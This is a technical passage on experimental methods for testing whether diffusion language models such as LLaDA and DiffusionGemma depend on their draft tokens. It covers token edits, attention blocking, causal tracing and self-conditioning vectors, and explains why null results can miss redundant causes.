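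The step at which the hold starts also matters. In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) tracked when features linked to topic, sentiment and style emerge during generation. In MDLM, a small masked model, topic was half formed after 2% of the steps and sentiment after 23%. In Dream, none of the three began to form until the last quarter. A hold that starts 10% of the way through would therefore come late for topic in MDLM and very early for all three in Dream. Individual numbers in a calculation may follow a different schedule, so it's safer to try several starting steps.

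### Restoring the original by hand

After a hold, the 9 may or may not come back. In the next intervention, the experimenter injects the 8, holds it for s passes, then writes the 9 back and lets the run continue. The clean copy has the 9 throughout, so once the 9 is written back, the edited position is the same in both copies. Any remaining difference between them must come from other positions or from values the sampler has saved.

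If the model didn't use the 8, the two canvases become and stay identical once the 9 is restored. If the model used the 8 to compute the product, the edited copy has 16 where the clean copy has 18. The experimenter can then check whether that difference lasts, as it always does under LLaDA's standard sampler.

This intervention also measures how much harm a repair prevents, which the TIPS totals could not show. Suppose 10 of 200 answers are wrong in the clean runs, 34 when the 8 stays to the end, and 26 when the 9 returns after four passes. Leaving the error in place then adds 24 wrong answers. Restoring the 9 prevents 8 of those, but the other 16 remain even though the error was temporary.

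Putting the 9 back beside a 16 makes the canvas contradictory. Ordinary repairs can also do this, so the state is less artificial than a long hold. But a sampler usually reopens a position when the model has come to assign its token a low probability, while the experimenter restores the 9 whether or not the 8 has become improbable. A sampler that can revise tokens may then change the 9 back to an 8 to match the 16. The experimenter has to decide in advance whether to prevent this, and should report the choice.

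For both interventions, the experimenter should save the canvas after every pass. Suppose only 12 of the 46 subtotal pairs with spillover after a four-pass hold still differ in the finished text, while all 10 of the linking-word pairs do. Comparing only the finished texts would give spillover rates of 6% and 5%, and the two tokens would again look alike. The experimenter should also save the probabilities at masked positions, because the 8 might lower the probability of 18 from 0.9 to 0.6 without changing the token the sampler writes.

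### Blocking attention to the edited position

In each layer of the model, every position takes in information from the others in proportions called attention weights. The experimenter can zero the weight on one position by setting its attention score to minus infinity before the model computes the weights. *VLA-Trace* (2026) uses this method at every layer to test which inputs matter in models that turn images and instructions into robot movements.

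To apply this to a draft, the experimenter runs the clean and edited copies twice, once normally and once with all other positions blocked from attending to the edited one. Suppose the product changes in 30 of 100 pairs normally but in only 2 with the block. Then 28 of the changes needed attention to the edited position, and the other 2 probably came through the sampler's choice of which positions to fill. If nothing uses the edited token, both counts are near zero.

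The block can also test the original token without an injected error. The experimenter compares an ordinary clean run with one where no other position can attend to the 9. If the product is 18 in both runs, the model had another way to reach it.

Blocking only the product's position from reading the 8 doesn't show whether the product used the 8 directly, because another position can read the 8 in an early layer and the product can read that position in a later one. *Learning from Context* describes the same leak in models meant to predict a token without seeing it. It closes the leak with an architecture in which each position gives other positions information only from its own input, and that information stays the same in every layer. This architecture has to be built in before training, and it made the output less like human text. Among models that could read their own positions, the one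 with this architecture scored 0.20 on a measure of similarity to human text, against 0.47 for one with ordinary attention. An experimenter working with LLaDA can block all positions from reading the edited one, but can't cleanly block a single route.

Blocking attention to the edited position hides its token, but also the information that position has picked up from the prompt and the rest of the draft by the middle layers. The remaining attention weights also grow, because they must still add up to 1. If the edited position had 20% of the weight, every other weight rises by a quarter (1/0.8 = 1.25).

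Some positions attract a lot of attention whatever token they hold. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that these positions, called sinks, often move from one denoising step to the next, and that diffusion models still perform well when researchers mask them. This suggests that blocking one position usually does limited damage. But the edited position may be a sink at some steps and not at others. A useful control is to block a position that gets a similar share of attention but shouldn't matter, such as the comma after the 9.

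### Keeping the original out of the draft

The text from which the model restores the 9 may itself have been built on the 9. Testing for this requires intervening before that text exists. The experimenter finds the step at which the 9 first appears in the clean run, restarts from just before it, and keeps that position masked while the rest of the canvas fills. The experimenter then lets the sampler fill the position at a chosen late step.

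In the control runs, the 9 stays visible until the same late step, when the experimenter masks it by forced remasking. Suppose the model restores it in 94 of 100 control runs. If the model also writes the 9 in 92 of 100 runs where it was never visible before that step, the text that leads the model to restore it didn't depend on its earlier presence. A rate of only 55 would mean that in many runs that text did depend on the earlier 9. The other tokens should then differ too, for instance by giving a different product.

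A mask is at least a familiar input. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which studies how LLaDA recalls facts, hides words with masks instead of adding random noise because the model processes partly masked text in both training and use. But a single mask that remains while everything around it is filled in is less usual, and the sampler may reveal another position early to reach the number it is due to reveal.

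A more serious weakness is that a masked position still takes part in the computation. *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains that ordinary masked models let all masked positions attend to one another and so predict them jointly. The model could compute the 9 internally at the masked position, and attention could pass it to the product's position. If the product is still 18, the model didn't need the written 9, but it may still have needed to do the subtraction. Blocking attention to the masked position as well would prevent this transfer. The paper also reports on models trained so that a masked position attends only to itself and to visible tokens, which prevents one masked position from using a result computed at another.

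The nearest published experiment removed tokens only briefly. *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models* remasked 20% of the tokens at one of LLaDA's 32 steps, let the run continue, and measured the loss of accuracy separately at those positions and at the others. The total loss peaked at 10.96 percentage points in the middle of the run, and 10.92 of those points came from the remasked positions. At step 2 the total loss was only 3.13 points, but 2.96 of them came from the other positions.

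Other positions therefore seem to have relied on these tokens early in the run and hardly at all by the middle, when most of the text had probably settled. An experimenter who intervened only in the middle would find almost no effect on other positions and could wrongly conclude that the tokens had never mattered. However, the passages were only 10 to 25 tokens long, and the losses are net figures, which may understate the harm.

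### Checking which value later tokens follow

An error can disturb later text without passing on its meaning. To test whether the meaning carries over, the experimenter inserts plausible alternatives that should lead to different results. The 8 used so far is a poor choice because 8 x 2 = 16, and the model could have copied 16 from the prompt, where it is the number of lamps the shop starts with. A 7 should lead to 14 and a 6 to 12, and neither result appears in the prompt.

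Suppose the experimenter changes the 9 to a 7 in 200 runs, and the product stays at 18 in 150 of them. If 42 of the other 50 runs give 14, and changing the 9 to a 6 gives 12 about as often, the product follows the edited number. If the 50 products are instead scattered over values such as 9, 16 and 20, the edit has disrupted the calculation without supplying a value for it. Spillover is the same in both cases because the product changes in 50 of the 200 runs. If the model doesn't use the token, the product stays at 18 whichever number replaces the 9. The clean runs show how often the model gives 14 without the edit.

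*Learning from Context* ran a test of this kind on grammar. It changed "key" to "keys" in phrases like "the key near the cabinets is", kept every other input fixed, and checked whether the model preferred "is" before the change and "are" after it. At one noise level, a model that predicts each position from the others alone got both right in 62.4% of 1,600 cases. A model that also read the input at the verb's own position never got both right, because it always preferred the verb already there. The first model's success also fell with distance, from over 90% when the verb was four positions from the subject to under 20% at seventeen. A later token may therefore fail to follow an edit because the edit is too far away, even though the model would use the same information nearby. The test measured a preference between two verbs in a single prediction, so it doesn't show what either model would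 write next.

A product of 14 also doesn't show how the 7 affected it. The model might have computed the product from the 7 directly, or from a different token that had already changed to fit the 7. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) makes the general point that token edits show that the output is sensitive to the token, but not where or how the model uses it.

### GRAFT's failed edits in continuous diffusion

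Some diffusion models keep the draft as a list of numbers at each position and choose words only at the last step. In *GRAFT*, Yang and Pan (2026) tried to make one such model, ELF, use rare words more often by editing the draft partway through. Their edits resemble the holding experiment, although they weren't testing whether ELF depends on its earlier drafts.

When Yang and Pan pulled chosen positions gently towards target words over several steps, later steps undid the change. Rare words made up 4.49% to 5.00% of the output, compared with 4.68% without the edits. When they instead wrote a word into the draft and held it there, the word could survive, but the share of invented non-words rose to between 2.2 and 4.5 times its usual 2.28%. Only words supplied before the first step and held throughout persisted reliably, and GRAFT became a method for choosing such words and restarting generation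 with them in place.

The small edits may have had no effect on neighbouring positions, or those positions may have changed and then recovered as the edits faded. Yang and Pan report the effects on the finished text, which would not show a change that disappeared before the end.

The damage from strong edits is poor evidence that neighbours used the inserted words. At moderate strengths, inserting a random word had a similar effect to inserting the model's top choice. Holding the same positions without changing their words gave only 2.48% non-words, and Yang and Pan attribute most of the damage to replacing ELF's continuous numbers with those of a single word. The damage looks like disruption, though counts of rare words and non-words would not show whether a neighbour had adapted to a particular word.

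The choice of word did matter when words were held from the start. In the smallest ELF model, GRAFT raised the share of rare words in the output from 5.01% to 9.76%, but the share rose only to 5.31% when Yang and Pan committed the model's top choices at the same positions. However, GRAFT inserted about 31 rare words into each sequence of up to 1,024 tokens, and these account for at least 3 of the 4.75 extra percentage points. The increase is therefore weak evidence that the surrounding text adapted. A direct test would hold a different word at the same position in each of two runs, starting from the first step, and compare the other positions after every pass. This would be fairly easy because GRAFT already restarts from the same noise each time.

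### Causal tracing

The five interventions show whether a token mattered, and some of them show when. Causal tracing also looks for where in the network its influence passed. Yao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *TimeROME-DLM*, adapted it to masked diffusion models to study how they recall facts. Their method compares three runs:

1. A clean run records the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes at each position.
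2. A corrupted run adds random noise to the words that name the subject of the fact, so that the model can no longer recall it.
3. A patched run repeats the corrupted run but restores the clean activations for the subject at one layer and one denoising step.

The effect of a patch is the rise in the log-probability of the right answer at later steps. LLaDA computes its activations afresh from the canvas on every pass, so a patch can affect later steps only by changing which tokens the sampler writes. (The paper's formula puts the same corrupted canvas in both terms, which would make the later effect zero, but its text says that the patched run continues on its own.)

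Across eight facts from invented biographies, restoring activations helped most in layers 8 to 19 of LLaDA's 32, at steps 1 and 2 of eight steps numbered 0 to 7. The model may also have used the information at other steps. When Yao and colleagues edited the model to suppress such facts, an edit at step 2 alone lowered the facts' log-probability by 32 nats (the natural-logarithm unit), while the same edit at every step lowered it by 83.

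Other traces place recall somewhat differently. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found an early site at the last word of the subject, mainly in the sublayers that process each position separately, and a late site at the answer's position, mainly in attention. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* also points to early sublayers that process positions separately. These findings may be compatible with those of Yao and colleagues, who saw the largest effect when they restored the running total that all the layers add to, since by layer 8 this total includes the output of earlier sublayers. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* also found that recall is more spread out in masked diffusion models than in autoregressive ones. If a patch at a single site fails to restore the answer, that is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't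 use the token.

All three studies traced words that name the subject of a fact, not draft tokens that the model later replaced. An experimenter would trace the 9 by using the run with the 8 as the corrupted run and restoring the activations at that position from the clean run, one pass at a time. If only a patch on the third pass restores the 18, the model probably set the product's value on that pass. Like a long hold, though, a patch creates a state that no ordinary run contains, because the canvas has an 8 while the activations at that position come from a 9.

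### Using attribution to choose where to intervene

Tracing every layer and step takes many runs. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (Aswal and Hudelot, 2026) describes DLIG, a method that gives a first look with less computation. At a chosen layer and step, DLIG measures how strongly the model supports either the tokens it has written so far or a fixed answer. It then masks the prompt, measures the support again, and uses gradients to divide the difference among the positions. For example, if the log-probability of 18 is −0.1 with the prompt and −2.4 without it, DLIG divides up the difference of 2.3.

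This could help an experimenter decide when to intervene. If the prompt's numbers strongly support 18 before the 9 appears, the product may not depend on the 9, and keeping the 9 out of the draft would be a good way to test that. If that support appears only afterwards, a hold should start at the step where the 9 appears.

DLIG can't replace these tests, because it keeps the draft the same in both measurements. The 9 is there with and without the prompt, so the difference DLIG divides up is the effect of the prompt. Masking the 9 and keeping the prompt would still measure the model's sensitivity on one fixed canvas, not what the sampler would write next or whether a later pass would undo it.

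High DLIG scores on the relevant facts also don't guarantee that the model used those facts correctly. In a multi-step reasoning task, Aswal and Hudelot found that the scores concentrated on the relevant facts about equally whether the model's answer was right or wrong. They describe the scores as hypotheses to confirm by intervention. They tested the method on only one model, with 355 million parameters.

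The table compares the five interventions across three histories of a draft token. It assumes shared random draws, a sampler that can revise tokens, and a model that carries only the canvas from one pass to the next. The last assumption does not hold for DiffusionGemma.

| Intervention | Nothing used the token | Other tokens used it, then recovered | Other tokens used it and stayed changed |
|---|---|---|---|
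| Hold the error for h passes | Spillover stays near zero at every h | Spillover rises with h during the run but is gone from the finished text | Spillover rises with h and remains in the finished text |
| Restore the original after s passes | The canvases match as soon as the original is back | The canvases differ at first and match later | The canvases still differ at the end |
| Block attention to the edited position | Little or no spillover with or without the block | The block removes the temporary spillover | The block removes the lasting spillover |
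| Keep the original masked from its first appearance | Other tokens come out the same, and the original returns as often as in the control | Other tokens differ for some steps, and the original returns once they recover | Other tokens stay different, and the original returns less often |
| Insert plausible alternatives | Later tokens keep their original values | Later tokens match each alternative for a while, then change back | Later tokens match each alternative to the end |

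## Influence that outlasts the visible token in DiffusionGemma

In DiffusionGemma, a token can keep influencing the text after it leaves the canvas, because each step receives the model's predictions from the previous step as well as the canvas. If an experimenter changes a visible 9 to an 8, those predictions can still carry the 9 into the next step.

### What passes between steps

According to Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), the model writes text in canvases of 256 tokens. Each canvas starts as random tokens from a vocabulary of about 262,000. The sampler takes at most 48 steps but averages about 12, because it stops once the predictions are confident and have stopped changing.

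At every step, the model predicts all 256 positions and the sampler draws a candidate token for each. The sampler then accepts candidates in order of increasing entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are, until the accepted entropies add up to more than 0.1. Every other position gets a new random token. If five positions have entropies of 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.4 and 0.9, the sampler accepts the first three, which add up to 0.09, and the fourth, which takes the total past 0.1. The fifth position gets a random token.

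The sampler chooses which tokens to accept anew at every step, so an accepted token can still disappear. In *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) recorded these choices in 600 generations and counted 4,524 cases in which an accepted position went back to noise. The average was 7.5 per generation and the median was 2, and 220 generations had none.

Within a canvas, the sampler doesn't lock in errors, because the finished text consists of the most probable token at each position in the last pass. An injected error therefore survives only if the model predicts it again. *Fast at the Frontier, Wrong at the Fallback* (2026) tested the effect of allowing revisions by freezing every token at its first acceptance. Accuracy fell by 2.7 points over 2,361 problems from four tasks. Some revisions evidently improve the answer, though this result doesn't show whether other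 positions had used the old tokens before they were replaced.

The sampler also passes on a self-conditioning vector for each position. Engels and colleagues give the formula:

S = softmax(ℓ / τ) · W

Here ℓ holds the model's scores for every token at each position, and τ is a temperature that falls from 0.8 towards 0.4 during the run, which sharpens the probabilities. W is the table of embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the model. The softmax turns the scores into probabilities, so each resulting vector is an average of all the token embeddings, weighted by those probabilities. At the next step, the model passes the vector through a small network and adds the result to the embedding of the token on the canvas.

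Suppose the vocabulary had only two tokens, 9 with the embedding (1, 0) and 8 with the embedding (0, 1). If the model gives 9 a probability of 0.9 and 8 a probability of 0.1, the vector is 0.9 × (1, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 1) = (0.9, 0.1). The sampler will draw 8 as its candidate one time in ten, but the vector is (0.9, 0.1) whichever token it draws. Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained* describes the vector as a memory of the model's earlier predictions and its confidence in them.

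When the sampler rejects a candidate, it discards the token but keeps the vector. A position can therefore show a random token on the canvas while its vector carries a strong guess to the next step. This is probably common because the entropy limit of 0.1 is strict. A position with 0.98 on one token and 0.02 on another has an entropy of about 0.1, which uses up the limit by itself. A guess made with only moderate confidence will usually reach the next step only through the vector.

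### Editing the token and the vector

Suppose the lamp problem's canvas reads "16 - 3 - 4 = 9, and", and the model's last prediction at the position of the 9 was 0.97 for 9 and 0.03 for 8. The experimenter then changes the visible 9 to an 8. At the next step, the input at that position combines the embedding of 8 with a vector in which 9 still has a weight of 0.97. If the model quickly predicts 9 again, it may have worked the number out from the rest of the text or read it from the vector, and the speed of the repair doesn't show which. This is inferred from the architecture, not measured, but it applies to any repair test on this model that edits only the canvas.

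The vector can also hide spillover, because every other position can attend to the edited one and pick up the 9 there. So a product that stays at 18 may still depend on the 9.

A fair test has to change both the visible token and the vector. The experimenter can swap the probabilities of 9 and 8 and recompute the vector, so that 8 has a weight of 0.97. Alternatively, they can set the vector at that position to zero, which removes the evidence for 9 without adding any for 8. Every canvas starts with zero vectors, and Google's published fine-tuning recipe uses them for half of the training examples. But in those cases the whole canvas has zero vectors, so a single zero vector among ordinary ones is a less familiar input for the model.

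*Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) takes the second approach for a different purpose, which is to make DiffusionGemma follow security rules when it operates software tools. If correcting a tool's name leaves behind arguments meant for the old tool, the method replaces the affected stretch with random tokens and resets the vectors there, so that information from the old prediction doesn't carry over.

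Editing the two separately shows how much influence each one has. The counts below are made up and assume 100 pairs in each arm, with shared random draws.

| What the experimenter changes from 9 to 8 | Model predicts 9 at the next step | Product differs at some step |
|---|---|---|
| Visible token only | 96 | 3 |
| Vector only | 90 | 8 |
| Both | 41 | 37 |

In the first row, the model corrects nearly every error, but most of those repairs needed the copy of the 9 in the vector. When the experimenter changes both the visible 9 and that copy, the model recovers the 9 less than half the time and the product often changes. The product therefore depends on the 9 more than the first row alone would suggest.

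The sampler recomputes the vector after every pass, so the 9 keeps its weight only while the model keeps predicting it. To hold an error in place for several passes, an experimenter therefore has to overwrite both the token and the vector each time.

Changing both the token and the vector at one position still leaves the vectors at every other position. Suppose the product's position holds a random token, but the model already gives 18 a probability of 0.6 there because of the 9. That guess passes to the next step even if the experimenter changes the 9. LLaDA carries only the canvas forward, so the experimenter only has to intervene before the product appears in the text. With DiffusionGemma, the experimenter has to intervene before the model starts to predict the product, and can find that step only by looking at the probabilities.

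### What the vectors contain

To check whether the vectors contain reasoning that nobody can read, Engels and colleagues cut each vector down to a few tokens and tested DiffusionGemma on coding, competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. One version kept the eight most probable tokens at each position, and another kept every token with a probability above 0.03. In both, they left the kept tokens' probabilities unchanged and divided the remaining probability equally among the rest of the vocabulary. Both versions performed as well as the unmodified model.

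If a position has probability 0.70 on 9, 0.25 on 8, 0.04 on 12 and 0.01 in total on everything else, the version with the threshold keeps three tokens. It can keep at most 33, since 34 probabilities above 0.03 would add up to more than 1.

The researchers then examined the kept tokens in responses to 800 prompts from real users. They counted a token as a recognisable guess if it matched the final token at its own position or at one up to ten places away, or if it was among the 50 tokens with the most similar embeddings to one of those final tokens. With the 0.03 threshold, more than 85% of the kept tokens met this definition even in the first steps. Keeping the top eight left many that didn't, especially late in the run, when one token had almost all the probability and the other seven were close to arbitrary.

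Common tokens can easily pass the test by luck. A window of 21 positions will usually contain a comma, so a stray comma would count as a guess for a nearby position. Rarer words would seldom pass this way, because the tokens in the window and their near neighbours number at most 1,071 (21 × 51), or 0.4% of the vocabulary.

This result is useful for repair tests because a short list of token probabilities describes most of what a vector needs to carry, and the experimenter can edit that list. It doesn't justify ignoring the vectors, because both versions kept the strongest guesses. A 9 with a weight of 0.97 would have passed through either version untouched, and a 9 with a weight of 0.04 would also have passed through the version with the threshold.

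The benchmark results are also averages, and Engels and colleagues leave open whether particular problems need more than a few tokens per vector. A follow-up post, *Does DiffusionGemma Do Latent Reasoning*, also found that performance mostly held up, but that models can sometimes learn to use information in the vectors.

### The 3 that becomes "Gold"

The draft digit that Engels and colleagues call causally necessary comes from a number puzzle. They asked DiffusionGemma to continue a sequence like the Fibonacci numbers, in which each term is the sum of the two before it, and to write "Gold" instead of 3 whenever a term ends in 3. In the ordinary Fibonacci sequence, for example, 13 follows 5 and 8, and the model should write it as "1Gold". The next term, 21, is the sum of 8 and 13, so the model needs a value that the finished text never shows.

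When DiffusionGemma gets this right, it often predicts the 3 first, and "Gold" replaces the 3 only after the later terms have settled. Engels and colleagues conclude that the model used the 3 to compute the later terms. If so, this is a clear case of override.

Engels and colleagues base their evidence on the order in which the top predictions appeared, but other explanations also fit it. The model could get 21 without the written 13, as 5 + 8 + 8, or it could compute 13 at another position within a single pass. The 3 might then come first only because it is the ordinary continuation and the replacement rule takes longer to apply. They mention that Gemini 2.5 Pro, another Google model, can't do the task without writing out its reasoning. This makes it more plausible that DiffusionGemma also needs an intermediate step, but that step need not be the 3 at that position.

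Paired continuations would test this directly. The experimenter would save the run at a step where the 3 has appeared but the model does not yet clearly predict the later terms, then continue from there in two copies. In one copy, they would change the 3 to a 4 in both the canvas and the vector and hold it for a few passes. If the model uses the digit, the next term in that copy should be 22 instead of 21.

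That result would establish dependence. Necessity is a stronger claim, that the model couldn't have got the later terms right without the 3. To test it, the experimenter would start before the 3 has any significant probability and, at every pass, move that probability to "Gold" in the vector and keep the 3 off the canvas. If the later terms still come out right as often as usual, the draft 3 wasn't necessary.

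Engels and colleagues list activation patching across denoising steps, a method closely related to these tests, as an open problem. Their companion post, *How Transparent Is DiffusionGemma and Why It Matters*, also calls the causal relationship between tokens on a single canvas unclear. "Causally necessary" is best read as a hypothesis based on the trace.

The switch to "Gold" may not end the influence of the 3 either. If the model gives "Gold" a probability of 0.9 and 3 a probability of 0.08, the vector still contains some of the 3, which can affect later terms. In some runs the 3 stays the top prediction and "Gold" remains the second or third choice, but "Gold" may still have influenced other positions.

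### The 9 that becomes an 8

In the Fibonacci case, the claim is that a draft digit shaped the text after it. In the count of square numbers between 400 and 800, Engels and colleagues claim that the influence ran the other way, with reasoning further along the canvas changing the answer at the start.

The model's first guesses there differed in length. At step 3 it was split about equally between a one-digit and a two-digit answer, with 12 as the leading two-digit guess. A second digit would shift every later word by one position, so the model was in effect holding two versions of the sentence. By step 4 it had settled on one digit. The answer changed from 9 to 8 as the model worked out the square roots of 400 and 800, and it was much more confident in the 8 than in the 9.

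The 9 may have been a reasonable answer. The whole-number roots run from 20 to 28, which makes nine squares if 400 is included, so the change could reflect a different reading of "between".

Nothing in the trace suggests that the reasoning used the 9, and the 9 may never have been on the canvas. The display that Engels and colleagues used shows the most probable token at each position, which is not always the token on the canvas. The model had only moderate confidence in the 9, so the sampler had probably put a random token there. An experimenter who edited the token on the canvas would then replace one random token with another and learn nothing about the 9.

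The experimenter would edit the reasoning to test whether it changed the answer. If the model gets its answer from the last root, changing that root from 28 to 29 in both the canvas and the vector should raise the answer from 8 to 9.

The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* has a similar example, again with the answer first. The model was asked for 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9², and its top prediction went from −1 to −15 to −25, which is correct. The run finished in five steps. The report attributes the correction to the emerging reasoning. That may be right, but −15 already ends in the correct digit, so the model may instead have been working out the answer at the answer's own positions.

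### When the first answer locks in

Engels and colleagues sometimes saw the model settle on an answer and the words around it before the reasoning had converged, and then have trouble changing them. This was common when a new answer would have needed a different number of tokens, as with 12 and 9, but it also happened in other cases. They suggest that the model may be able to correct an answer only while its uncertainty about that answer is still high enough.

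Lock-in can also come from a sampler that makes answers permanent. *Answer First, Reason Later* tested this with a marked slot for the answer. Compared with an equal delay at a position in the reasoning, delaying the answer slot raised accuracy on all three models. DiffusionGemma's sampler lets the answer change at every step, so its lock-in has to come from the model's predictions or from a run that stops too soon.

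The vector is probably one reason a wrong answer persists. A wrong answer with a probability of 0.95 passes most of that weight to the next step, where the model receives it as input when predicting the same position again. The visible token and the surrounding text can also favour the old answer. An experimenter could separate these causes by putting a random token at the answer's position, setting the vector there to zero, and continuing the run. If the wrong answer comes back, the rest of the canvas or its vectors support it. If the right answer appears, the old prediction at that position was probably keeping the wrong one in place.

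An answer that settles early can still be correct. In one DiffusionGemma example in *LOCKR*, the answer was 31 at all nine observations, which was correct. A classifier based on surface features estimated the risk of a wrong answer at 0.57, while one based on the model's hidden states estimated it at 0.0002. This example was chosen as an illustration, so it is weak evidence of how well either classifier works in general.

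The model's confidence doesn't reliably indicate bad lock-in either. Asaria and colleagues compared right and wrong responses and found that the model had been more confident in the right one about 75% of the time on grade-school mathematics problems, but 47% of the time on factual questions, which is no better than guessing.

### Finished canvases and other memories

The self-conditioning vectors last only as long as their canvas. When a canvas is finished, the model encodes its text, caches the result for later canvases, and starts the next one with random tokens and zero vectors. A 3 that became "Gold" can therefore affect the next canvas only through the finished text it helped shape.

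The cache creates a similar problem for experimenters. If they change a token in a finished canvas but leave the cache alone, the model will still read the original. They have to re-encode that token and everything after it, because each later token's encoding depends on the tokens before it.

Some masked models also carry more than the canvas between steps, whereas the standard method described in *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) carries only the canvas. *Simple Self-Conditioning Adaptation for Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) gives the model its previous prediction as well as the canvas, so a repair test on such a model has to edit both, as on DiffusionGemma.

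*MetaState* (2026) goes further by adding a working memory that persists across steps. Changing the token and the latest prediction may not be enough, because the memory could still hold information from several steps earlier. The experimenter would have to restart from before the token appeared, or replace the memory with one from a run where the token never appeared.

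## Why a null result does not prove that the draft was unused

Suppose an experimenter changes the 9 in the lamp problem to an 8, the model restores the 9, and the rest of the draft matches the clean run at every step. This shows that nothing else in the draft depended on that token alone after the edit. But the model may still have used it. Another token may have carried the same information, so that either was enough, which is called overdetermination. Or the model may have used the 9 in the clean run but had a backup that took over once the 9 was gone, which is called preemption.

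The usual counterfactual test counts one event as a cause of another only if the second would not have happened without the first. This test can miss a cause when something else would have produced the same effect. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) gives two standard examples. In the first, lightning and an arsonist's match both start a forest fire, and either would have been enough. In the second, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it if Suzy had not thrown. The forest would still have burned without the match, and the bottle would still have broken without Suzy's throw, so the test counts neither the match nor the throw as a cause.

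### Two copies of a number

The same thing can happen on a canvas that reads "16 - 3 - 4 = 9, so it sells 9 for", followed by a mask where the clean run puts 18. We assume for now that the model can't work out the 18 from the prompt or the subtraction.

If either copy of the 9 is enough, changing one leaves the product at 18, and only changing both affects it. In the preemption case, the model uses the first copy and turns to the second only when the first doesn't fit the surrounding text. Changing the first copy then makes the model use the second, and changing the second does nothing because the model wasn't using it, so again neither change affects the product.

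Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl improved the test by holding other variables fixed while changing the suspected cause. Their 2001 and 2005 versions can hold some of those variables at values they did not actually have. In the forest example, the test can assume there was no lightning, which makes the match a cause. Halpern's 2015 version holds variables only at their actual values. Since lightning did strike, the match is no longer a cause by itself, but the match and the lightning together are. For the bottle example, Halpern adds a variable for whether Billy's rock hits the bottle. It didn't, so the test removes Suzy's throw while still keeping Billy's rock from hitting. The bottle then survives, which makes Suzy's throw a cause.

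The experimenter would record how much the second 9 on the canvas contributes to the prediction of the product in the clean run, then impose that contribution on the edited run. Holding the token itself at 9 would change nothing. The table shows the product under each possible history.

| Change | Either copy is enough | First copy used, second is a backup | Neither copy used |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 9 becomes a 7 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
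| Second 9 becomes a 7 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| First 9 becomes a 7, with the second copy's contribution held at its clean level | 18 | Not 18 | 18 |
| Both become 7 | Not 18 | Not 18 | 18 |

Holding the contribution fixed is difficult in a real model because information from the second copy can also reach the product through other positions. Changing both copies is much easier and detects both kinds of hidden use, but it can't distinguish between them.

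*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies these ideas to neural networks and recommends testing sets of components as well as single ones. Mueller writes that in a case of preemption, removing components one at a time would still find the first cause. That is true only if the backup only partly compensates, because a perfect backup would leave the output unchanged.

Mueller also argues against expecting perfect redundancy everywhere. Several causes of one output usually add up, so removing one has a smaller but measurable effect. In 2024, nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination, where each cause is sufficient by itself, in a large language model. Changing one copy may therefore lower the probability of 18 without changing the token, which is another reason to save the probabilities.

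### Self-repair inside a network

Preemption does occur inside language models. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a seven-billion-parameter autoregressive model on 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts, then measured the logit of the model's top answer, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. A later attention layer often contributed more to this logit, and other layers that normally lowered it did so less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. If such a layer contributed 2 points to the logit, removing its contribution would lower the total by only about 0.6.

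Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, in several model families and on general text. They measured self-repair by comparing a head's direct contribution to the logit with how much the logit fell when they removed the head. If a head contributes 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the logit rose after they removed a useful head.

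Some of this self-repair may be a side effect of the intervention. Removing an attention head changes the size of the activations, and a normalization step then rescales what is left. Rushing and Nanda attribute up to about 30% of the self-repair to this rescaling. They warn that such internal states never occur in training, so a model's response to them can be misleading.

Both studies changed components within a single pass, whereas a repair test changes an input token. In a diffusion model, later layers could compensate for a wrong token in one pass, and the sampler could replace it in the next. But these percentages come from autoregressive models, so they are weak evidence of how often either kind of repair happens in LLaDA or DiffusionGemma.

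### Mistakes in chains of thought

Experiments that insert mistakes into a chain of thought are closer to a repair test, because they also edit text. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) took reasoning written by a 175-billion-parameter model and had another language model rewrite one sentence to contain a mistake. The original model then continued from that sentence. Averaged over the possible positions of the mistake, the final answer changed about 7% of the time on easy science questions and 52% of the time on algebra problems.

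The model answered 96% of the easy science questions correctly with or without written reasoning, so it clearly had a backup way to reach the answers. On the algebra problems, reasoning raised accuracy from 28% to 43%. But accuracy doesn't always show whether a model has a backup. On a set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, yet mistakes in the reasoning changed about 31% of the answers.

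In *The Reliance Hypothesis*, Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared the same questions in languages that models know well and languages they know less well. They replaced one word in the reasoning with its opposite. On questions that mainly test knowledge, this shifted the probability of the model's answer in 4% of cases in English and 35% in Yoruba. The models probably needed the reasoning less in English because they could recall more of the facts. However, only 35% of the Yoruba responses were usable, compared with 97% in English, so the two sets may differ in other ways.

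Redundancy can also hide dependencies between sentences in a text. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, removed one sentence at a time from a model's reasoning and counted a later sentence as dependent if its meaning changed. In their example, removing a sentence that gave the length of a sprint as 60 metres did not affect a later sentence that gave the same length, so they counted the removed sentence as having no influence. But the prompt also gives the length, so the model may have used either source. People picked the influential sentence only 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Some of their wrong choices may have been sentences that the model used but did not need.

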